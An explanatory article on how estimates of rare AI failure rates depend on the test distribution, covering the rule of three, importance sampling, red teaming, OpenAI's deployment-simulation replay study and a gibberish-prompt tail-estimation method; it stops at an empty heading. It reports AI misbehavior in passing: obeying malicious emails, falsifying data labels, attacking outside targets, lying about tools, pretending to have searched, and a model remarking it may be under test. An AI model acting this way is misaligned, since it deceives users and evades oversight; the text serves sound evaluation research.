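# How estimates of rare AI failures depend on assumptions about the search distribution

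## What an estimate of a rare failure measures

A rare failure of an AI system is a harmful or badly wrong behavior that appears in a small fraction of its uses. A chatbot might give working instructions for a poison once in a million requests, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) might delete a customer's files once in a hundred thousand jobs. Developers want to know such rates before release because even unlikely failures happen regularly when a system is heavily used. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each one harmfully, which produces one harmful answer a day on average.

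An evaluation set usually has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). To estimate a rare failure's frequency, an evaluator can count failures in a random sample, search for failures on purpose, or extrapolate from milder ones. The reliability of the estimate depends largely on which queries the evaluator tested.

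### System, failure region, reference distribution

A failure probability is defined for a particular system, failure region and reference distribution. The system is the model together with its settings and any surrounding filters or tools. The failure region is the set of inputs, outputs or whole runs that count as the failure. In practice, a program, model or person acts as a judge and sets the region's boundary by labelling each output as a failure or not. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 would have made the region larger and the rate at least as high. The reference distribution specifies which inputs count and how often each occurs, for instance a list of equally likely prompts.

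People tend to forget the reference distribution. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean "the reliability of the product working in a particular environment". They noted that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. Test results carry over to real use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use.

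The inputs and conditions that a system will meet after release form its deployment distribution. Evaluators cannot sample from this distribution before release, and the reference distribution, over which they define the failure rate, may not match it. They may also draw tests from a separate search distribution because failures are more common there. Suppose a developer defines the failure rate over last month's logged conversations and hires testers to write adversarial prompts. The logs are the reference distribution, the testers' prompts come from the search distribution, and next month's traffic is the deployment distribution. An estimate that is exactly right for the logs may still be wrong for next month's traffic.

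### Chance in the input and chance in the answer

Language models usually pick words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the failure its elicitation probability. The overall failure rate is the average elicitation probability over the reference distribution, so very different systems can have the same rate.

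Suppose two hypothetical models have different failure patterns. Model A always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never fails on the rest, while Model B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time it answers any prompt. An evaluator who collects one answer per prompt cannot tell them apart, but a user who sends the same request 10,000 times can. With Model B, that user has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, whatever the request, while with Model A either every answer fails or none does.

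Jones and colleagues define several quantities that distinguish such cases. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries is answered once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i.

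| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Worst-query risk, 10,000 queries | 100% if a bad prompt turns up (a 63% chance), otherwise 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Behavior frequency, threshold 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk, 10,000 queries, averaged over draws of the queries | 63% | 63% |

Real models behave a good deal like Model B. Angell and colleagues sent 313 plainly harmful requests, with no trick wording, to five safety-trained open models. With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate under greedy decoding but reached only 63.9% with repeated sampling.

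The 74% is the share of requests for which at least one of 10,000 answers was judged harmful. This share is sensitive to errors by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would put about 63% of requests in the count even if no answer were harmful. Such errors probably do not explain most of the result, since Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9% under the same judge. If the judge errs equally often on all the models, the 17.9% implies that it wrongly flags at most roughly one in 50,000 answers.

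### What counting costs

The simplest method is direct sampling, in which an evaluator draws inputs from the reference distribution, runs the system on them, and counts the failures. Each complete run of the model on a task or prompt is a rollout. If rollouts fail independently with probability p, the first failure occurs after 1/p rollouts on average, but one failure gives only a very rough estimate. The typical relative error after n rollouts is about 1/√(np), so an estimate within 10% requires around 100 failures, or around 100 million rollouts for a one-in-a-million failure.

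Usually the evaluator sees no failures at all and wants to know what the clean record rules out. If the true probability is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any larger p would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so this value is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, which gives the shortcut p ≈ 3/n, known to doctors as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it (for n above 30) to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

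A thousand tests without a failure are thus consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes 2,995,731 tests without a failure. The 95% confidence level means that a system whose true failure rate is above the limit would pass every test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of being safe, which would also depend on what the evaluator believed before testing.

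### The problem in aviation software

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft, for which Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. In their analysis of failure-free testing, an observer with no prior opinion gives a program that has run for t hours without failing an even chance of running another t hours without failing. That observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours of testing to give it an even chance of a billion more. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours must essentially have believed that figure before testing.

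In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to observe a failure in testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the first failure would take over 1.1 million years to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

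The number of tests is less of an obstacle for language models. Angell and colleagues generated 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests, or over three million answers per model. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, had already noticed that as computers made very long simulated tests of ordinary software feasible, other doubts came to matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the judge could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence someone can collect about it.

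The estimate then depends on the other conditions behind the 3/n rule. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists them as given in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The tests must follow the same distribution as real demands, they must be independent, and some mechanism must detect every failure. A nuclear reactor's protection system comes close to meeting the last two conditions, because it restarts from the same state after each shutdown and the correct response to each simulated incident is known.

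Tests of a language model can easily fail to be independent. An evaluator who samples 100 answers to each of 3,000 prompts and finds no failures has 300,000 clean rollouts but only 3,000 independent draws from the reference distribution. For failures like Model A's, this record supports an upper limit of one prompt in 1,000, and the extra answers don't lower it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that an assessor can include doubt about independence in the calculation and still obtain a conservative bound. A mismatch between tests and real use is harder to account for.

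### A region the tests never reach

Suppose an evaluator runs 300,000 independent tests and finds no failures. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that 0.1% of real use consists of a kind of request the tests never included, such as requests in a language nobody on the test team speaks, and that the system fails on 10% of them. These failures alone make up 0.1% × 10% of real use, so the true failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the upper limit.

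The calculation is correct, but the limit applies to the distribution that the evaluator sampled, not to real use. If the tests had come from real use, about 300 of them would have fallen in the missing slice and about 30 would have failed. More tests from the same distribution would widen the gap between the limit and the true rate in real use. Three million tests without a failure would lower the limit to one in a million, but the true rate would not change and would then be a hundred times higher than the limit.

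Sampling a class of demands too thinly causes a similar problem. Bishop and Povyakalo work through an example of a system that faces five classes of demand and passes 3,000 tests, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.1% on its failure probability. One class received only six of the tests because the engineers expected it to make up 0.2% of demands. If it actually makes up 10.2%, the limit rises to about 4%. Their approximation multiplies the original limit by the largest ratio, for any class, between its share of real demands and its share of tests.

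Once someone has identified the neglected class, testing it takes little extra work. In the same example, 300 more tests on that class, an increase of a tenth, would limit the worst-case failure rate to about 2.2 in 1,000. If a class has no tests, the estimate must allow for the possibility that the system fails there every time. For the missing 0.1% above, the defensible limit would be about 1 in 1,000, and even that requires knowing that the missing share is 0.1%.

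### What other methods add

A deliberate search can find failures that would take years to observe in ordinary use. Finding one proves that some inputs cause failure. It doesn't show how often failures occur in use, because how often a search hits a failure depends on how the search works. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use the example of fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software to make it crash. How often a fuzzer hits a bug depends on its input generator, and users may encounter the same bug constantly or never.

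Importance sampling turns the results of such a search into an estimate of the failure rate. The evaluator samples from a search distribution in which failures are more common and multiplies each failure by its importance weight, which is the sample's probability under the reference distribution divided by its probability under the search distribution. An answer that the model gives once in 100,000 samples and the search produces once in 100 gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is right on average if every possible failure has some chance of appearing in the search. But a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing will almost certainly be missing from a batch of ordinary size, and the estimate will probably be too low, with no sign of the error. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original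 model instead of a separate search model and shift effort toward half-written answers that look likely to end in the failure.

Extrapolation can estimate the probability of failures that no test has produced. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that each of up to 1,000 queries elicits a failure, then use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to project the highest such probability among tens of thousands of queries. The projection assumes that the worst queries outside the sample continue the pattern of the worst ones inside it. A small, separate cluster of much more dangerous queries would break this pattern and might not appear in the sample. Jones and colleagues also formally assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

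In adversarial search, or red teaming, people or models look for inputs that make a system fail. This gives developers failures they can study and fix, often ones that random sampling would never reach. If a search finds no failures, that shows that these searchers found none with the effort they spent. Estimating the probability of failure from that result requires a further assumption about how good the searchers were.

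### What "unverifiable" means

All of these methods depend on coverage, the fraction of the total failure probability that lies where the search distribution produces samples often enough for failures to be seen. The search yields an estimate of the numerator, the failure probability within its reach. The denominator also includes the failures that the search missed, and anyone who knew their total probability would already have the failure rate. Data from the search alone therefore cannot confirm its coverage, but a second method can reveal a gap by finding even one common failure that the first missed.

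Butler and Finelli describe a case where testing would probably not reveal that an estimate was too low. Some designers have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, hoping they fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, a three-version system would fail at a rate of about 3 in 10 billion per hour. If two versions in fact fail together once in 10 million hours, that estimate is too low by a factor of about 300, yet a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments of feasible length can disprove a model of independent failures but cannot confirm it at these reliability levels.

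One classical estimator estimates the chance that the next report will concern a defect nobody has yet seen. It divides the number of kinds of defect that testers reported exactly once by the total number of reports. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply it to beta tests and call it a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in just 53% of samples. The estimator also applies only to the population that produced the reports, so defects that beta testers have no chance of encountering do not affect it.

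Other assumptions are open to checking, at different times and prices.

| Assumption | What a check takes | When |
|---|---|---|
| The judge labels answers correctly | People relabel a sample, including answers that passed | Before release; costly if missed failures are rare |
| The method recovers small probabilities on the tested inputs | Brute-force sampling on the same inputs | Before release, at high cost |
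| The test mix matches real use | Logs of real use | After release, for the period in the logs |
| Failures outside the search's reach are negligible | Enough real use for them to occur, and someone to notice | After release, if at all |
| Future use will resemble past use | Waiting | Never in advance |

Jones and colleagues note that a beta test can partly correct for a mismatch between evaluation and deployment, but not for changes over time.

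Estimates from tests of AI agents can also depend on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations that split a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. Suppose the agent fails ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, its chance of completing the whole task then stays below 1% for 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress. An evaluator can often find out before release which rule applies. Both figures also rely on the transport assumption, which the paper's audit does not test, that the agent never does better in deployment, whatever has happened before, than it did from the prepared states.

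When only real use can show how rare a failure is, a developer can still control how many people the first uses expose. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) describes a way to do this for self-driving vehicles. As *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarizes it, deployment proceeds in stages, and at each stage the safe operation so far supports a cautious prediction for a limited period ahead. By the 3/n rule, setting an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate in real use still takes about three million real uses without a failure, assuming that uses are independent and someone notices every failure.

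## Counting failures on replayed conversations and test sets

Developers often publish failure counts in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the model worked in realistic office applications, such as email, web browsing and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The results table shows a rate of 0.0% each for destructive actions, service disruptions, weakened security and circumvented restrictions.

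A rate reported as 0.0% could be anything below 0.05% because of rounding. The table doesn't give the number of runs, which determines how much a 0.0% result rules out. By the 3/n rule, zero failures in 300 runs supports an upper limit of 1%, while zero in 30,000 supports 0.01%. The rate of service disruptions rose from 0.0% to 0.3% when OpenAI gave the model a policy on when to ask users for confirmation. One or two failures probably fell by chance into one batch of runs and not the other, which happens easily if a batch has a few hundred runs. The policy itself is unlikely to have caused disruptions.

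The system card reports counts for other results. The last column below gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate where there were no failures and a 95% confidence interval otherwise, assuming the runs are independent.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Failures | What the count supports |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on misleading hints, as an always-on agent | 0 of 151 tasks | Below 2% |
| Obeying malicious emails, 166 in each run | 0 of 100 runs | Below 3% of runs |
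| Falsifying data labels | 17 of 10,000 runs | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| Falsifying data labels after a prompt explains the harm | 0 of 20,000 runs | Below 0.015% |
| Attacking outside targets when the rules don't mention internet access | 60 of 499 samples | 9% to 15% |
| Attacking outside targets when the rules forbid internet access more explicitly | 2 of 500 samples | 0.05% to 1.4% |

OpenAI reports the first result as 0.00%, but 151 tasks without a failure only rule out failure rates above about one in 50. That is much less precise than the one in 10,000 that the two decimals suggest.

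In the email test, the limit depends on what counts as one test. Each of the 100 runs sent the agent 500 emails, including 166 that an attacker model had written to trick it. None of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded, so the limit would be 0.018% per email if each were an independent test. But the same agent handles all the emails in a run, and an agent that becomes suspicious after one attack may resist the rest. For the first malicious email an agent sees, there are only 100 independent tests, so the limit is 3%.

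Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the data-label tests. All the runs repeated one simulated research task, so even 20,000 of them don't set an upper limit on the failure rate in other tasks. Apollo gave little weight to the low rates it measured, partly because Astra's reasoning often included statements that it might be in a test.

The last two rows come from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which tested whether Astra would attack targets outside a simulated hacking challenge when internet access appeared to be open. Wording the rules more explicitly cut the failure rate by a factor of 30. An evaluator who ran 100 samples with only the more explicit wording would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures. Neither test can measure how explicitly real users word their rules, which is part of the deployment distribution.

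### Replaying real conversations

One way to avoid inventing a test set is to take the inputs from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed conversations that ChatGPT users had held with an earlier model. The method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
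2. Have the new model write the next answer, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehavior nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of failure and count how many answers a grader model flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

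This is direct sampling, with the old model's traffic as the reference distribution. Write D_old(h) for the share of old traffic with prefix h, and D_new(h) for its share after release. Let p(h) be the new model's elicitation probability on h in the real product, and q(h) the same probability in the replay. Then

forecast = Σ D_old(h) · q(h), and real rate = Σ D_new(h) · p(h),

where both sums run over all prefixes. The forecast is right if users keep sending the same mix of conversations and the replay behaves like the real product. It can also be right by luck, when errors of the two kinds cancel.

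Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The 20 categories of failure included hateful content, unsafe answers about self-harm, and dishonest behavior such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background.

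The sample contained only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and conversations from OpenAI's own employees and business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise. It also excluded the API, through which other companies build on the models, and the coding agent Codex. People may well choose a Temporary Chat for the requests they least want on record. The comparison after release could not show whether the excluded conversations differed from the sampled ones, because the real traffic went through the same filter as the replayed traffic.

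The comparison also can't reveal some errors by the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, because it only tests how well the forecast predicts what the grader will flag. A grader that missed half of all harmful answers would halve both the forecast and the measured real rate, and the two would still agree.

The estimated failure rate also depends on whether it covers the model alone or the whole deployed system. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published extrapolated rates for the model alone and expected lower rates in production, where other safeguards catch some of the bad answers.

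### How the forecasts did

The simplest question for a release decision is whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared how well the replay and Challenging Prompts predicted this. Challenging Prompts is a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and OpenAI reports results on it in its system cards. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7.

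Nobody can know before release which rates will change that much. In the 14 comparable cases with smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, about as good as guessing. A developer therefore can't assume that a forecast increase has a 92% chance of occurring.

Three of the test set's six misses concerned extremist content. Every model scored 0.0% on the difficult prompts in that category, so the scores did not show whether the rate in real use had risen or fallen. That rate rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers.

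The replay also forecasts the rates. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, that would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

A factor of 1.5 may be less impressive than it sounds, because failure rates often change little from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues therefore also tested the simple forecast that every rate will stay where it was for the previous model. Their figures for GPT-5.4 show how the two forecasts compare on some of the 20 categories.

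| Failures per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay detected the threefold rise in lying about tools, which the "nothing changes" forecast missed. Across all 20 categories, however, both methods had a median error of about 1.5. The replay was closer in 11 categories and further off in 9.

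Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the replay would be more accurate, and the data did not support it. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures, then averaged the difference in scores over the categories. If neither method were better, chance would produce an average at least as favorable to the replay 66% of the time. This score weights common failures heavily. The replay's gain on lying about tools and its loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

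The replay had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly due to how the groups are defined, since a forecast of no change must be off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second.

The direction of the errors also matters for safety. Five of the replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

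The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The replay predicted that the rate would fall to about a sixth of GPT-5.2's, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Chance doesn't explain an error this large. If the replay used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to three or four flagged answers. A count that small is hard to reconcile with a true replay rate above about 5 per 100,000.

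The main evidence that replay can discover new failures also comes from calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their automated search of replayed answers would have found it before release. They call this evidence limited because it concerns only one, fairly common behavior.

The accuracy figures above come from forecasts that Williams and colleagues registered on April 20, 2026, after GPT-5.4's release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They had registered a first set on March 6, before the release, using a less realistic replay. Only that first set could have informed a release decision, and it did not significantly beat either the "nothing changes" forecast (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13).

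After seeing the results, the team also found and fixed two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had made the replay look better. After the corrections, the replay still beat rate estimates from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as a confirmed prediction. The comparison was also fairly easy for the replay to win, because the team converted test scores into real rates by fitting a line for each category through only three earlier models.

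### Where the error came from

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate the two sources of error. They replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations. Users were then the same on both sides, so any gap between this replay and the real rate had to come from the replay environment. Comparing the replay on GPT-5.4's prefixes with the one on GPT-5.2's prefixes isolated the effect of outdated conversations. As ratios, the two parts multiply to give the whole error:

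forecast / real rate = (replay on old prefixes / replay on new prefixes) × (replay on new prefixes / real rate).

If outdated prefixes double a rate and an unfaithful environment halves it, the forecast looks perfect.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was its use of different software from the live product to generate the replayed answers, which it has since corrected. If so, later forecasts should be better, though the GPT-5.4 results can't confirm this. This breakdown of the errors couldn't have been made before release because it requires conversations with the released model.

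Tools are harder to reproduce than software settings. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one job, reading files and sending requests to other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the evaluator wants to predict. Williams and colleagues studied about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees, using another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

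To measure realism, they showed a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. This suggests that typical simulated sessions are realistic, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures, because a simulator could pass the test and still get wrong the one session in a thousand that leads to a failure. As a more direct check, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and got failure rates close to the real ones.

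OpenAI later used the method on GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, finding none gives an upper limit on the rate of about one in 18,000 tasks. The limit applies to OpenAI employees' work with simulated tools, and only to plans the monitor would recognize. OpenAI describes the results as a signal about its internal use of Astra more than a direct measure of safety outside the company, where the work is different.

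### Whether yesterday's users stand in for tomorrow's

The breakdown for GPT-5.4 suggests that a few months' change in users did limited harm to the forecasts. To test a larger change, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to replay 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published.

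Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. So for ordinary chat, prompts from different people two or three years earlier still helped predict failure rates.

Some forecasts miss by much more than the average, though. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of about 11. With that margin of error, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

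The large errors were concentrated in the six categories most tied to using tools and carrying out long tasks, including fabricated facts and lying about tools. Raw errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Very small counts can inflate such a ratio, but the difference remained significant under a score that accounts for this. WildChat contains few conversations that involve tools or long tasks. In about two-thirds of the sample, the user wrote no more than two messages, and 3% of the conversations consisted of a single greeting.

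Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, long after those conversations had taken place. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new failure if they contain the kind of request that triggers it, but not if that request depends on something users couldn't do at the time.

Gradual change is a concern even when comparing a model with its immediate successor. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly failure rates and found that, for the median category, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during deployment. The team had drawn prefixes from a long period to smooth out seasonal effects, but later concluded that the most recent weeks might have been a better choice.

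Users may also change what they ask in response to the new model. Someone whose requests the old model always refused has probably stopped sending them, and may start again after hearing that the new one complies. The replay can't capture this because it holds the conversation fixed and generates only one answer. Early experiments that replayed several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. They checked forecasts against real use only for successive GPT-5 models in ChatGPT.

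### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says that the method, as used in these experiments, can't be expected to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages would contain one failure on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

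The limit for discovering new kinds of failure is higher, because a search may miss a failure that appears only once or twice. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind of failure that occurred at least ten times in the roughly 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. They also allowed for up to ten undiscovered kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. These assumptions give a threshold of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000, and a failure at that rate would appear 20 times on average. The audit found no new kind, which supports the claim that none was more common than the threshold.

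Real use after release provides a proper check on forecasts of common failures. At the real rate of 35.2 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 answers contains about 246 cases of calculator hacking, and chance would typically change that number by about 6%. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 implies about 12 cases, so it was clearly wrong.

Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million answers. The replay will almost certainly contain no examples, and 700,000 real answers will contain 0.07 on average, so the forecast and the outcome will probably agree at zero. But even if the failure were ten times more common, the real answers would contain no examples about half the time. The agreement is therefore very weak evidence that the failure is as rare as one in ten million.

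Grading more real traffic would help, and a busy product has plenty of it. Setting an upper limit of one in ten million on the failure rate requires about 30 million graded answers without a failure. If the grader raised a false alarm once in 100,000 answers, it would raise 300 in that sample, compared with about three real failures if the true rate were one in ten million. People could review all the alarms, but not the tens of millions of answers that the grader passed. Users would also have already encountered any failures in this traffic.

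Williams and colleagues propose finding rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations that look risky and reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. This would still miss failures that arise only in conversations unlike any in the old traffic, such as those involving a tool introduced with the new model.

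## Probabilities under prompt distributions built by the evaluator

An evaluator who replays real conversations can test only what users happened to send. The evaluator can instead define the reference distribution with a procedure that generates artificial prompts. The evaluator then knows the distribution exactly, can sample from it without limit, and can search it for rare failures while tracking their probability. The resulting failure rate applies to the generated prompts, which may look nothing like those of real users.

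### From random numbers to prompts

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a recipe of this kind called RARETRAP. It relies on a second language model, the surrogate. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. RARETRAP draws a list z of 200 independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, then uses it to fill 40 positions in a prompt. For position ℓ it computes a point in the surrogate's embedding space:

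e_ℓ = μ + C^(1/2) · Q · R_ℓ · z.

Here μ is the average of the surrogate's token embeddings and C is their covariance. Q is a random matrix that maps the 200 numbers into the much larger embedding space, and R_ℓ is a random rotation for position ℓ. Eshra and colleagues draw these matrices once and keep them fixed. The token whose embedding is nearest to the resulting vector goes into position ℓ. Each z therefore gives one prompt, and a prompt's probability is the chance of drawing a z that leads to it.

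Most of these prompts are short strings of gibberish that mix characters from different scripts and make no clear request. The evaluator only has to send them to the tested model and read the answers, so the method also works on proprietary models.

Eshra and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if its severity score reached a threshold. They used two scores. The first is the answer's length, with a threshold of 20,000 tokens. The second measures repetition, using the share of two-, three- and four-token sequences in the answer that are distinct. It approaches 1 when the model keeps repeating itself, and its threshold is 0.99. The open-weight models used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the prompt.

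### Reaching a rare failure in steps

RARETRAP estimates small probabilities by subset simulation, which replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. Let F₁, F₂, …, F_m be events of rising severity, each containing the next, with F_m the failure itself. Then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_(m−1)).

Suppose 10% of prompts get answers longer than 500 tokens, 10% of those get more than 1,500, 10% of those get more than 5,000, and 10% of those reach 20,000. The failure probability is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

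In practice, the algorithm sets the intermediate thresholds as it goes. It sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers, and the shortest of these answers sets the first threshold. It then makes small random changes to the z behind each kept prompt. The search moves to the changed prompt if its answer still passes the threshold, and otherwise stays where it was. Nine such steps from each of the 100 starting points bring the sample back to 1,000, now concentrated on longer answers, and the process repeats. Four levels take 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 queries. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, direct sampling with 3,700 queries would produce 0.37 failures on average.

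Statisticians also call the method adaptive multilevel splitting (*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, 2014). Webb, Rainforth and colleagues described an early use on neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They tested 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of the properties could be violated. Ten billion random inputs missed the violations of eight of these, while splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each.

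That test suited the method because the severity score was a numerical margin between the network's outputs, which changes gradually as the input changes. The choice of score strongly affects accuracy. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, *SCARCE* (2026) reports average errors 400 to 500 times smaller with learned severity scores than with traditional subset simulation. Accuracy is still limited by how well the learned representation separates failures from normal cases.

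### Failures with no milder version

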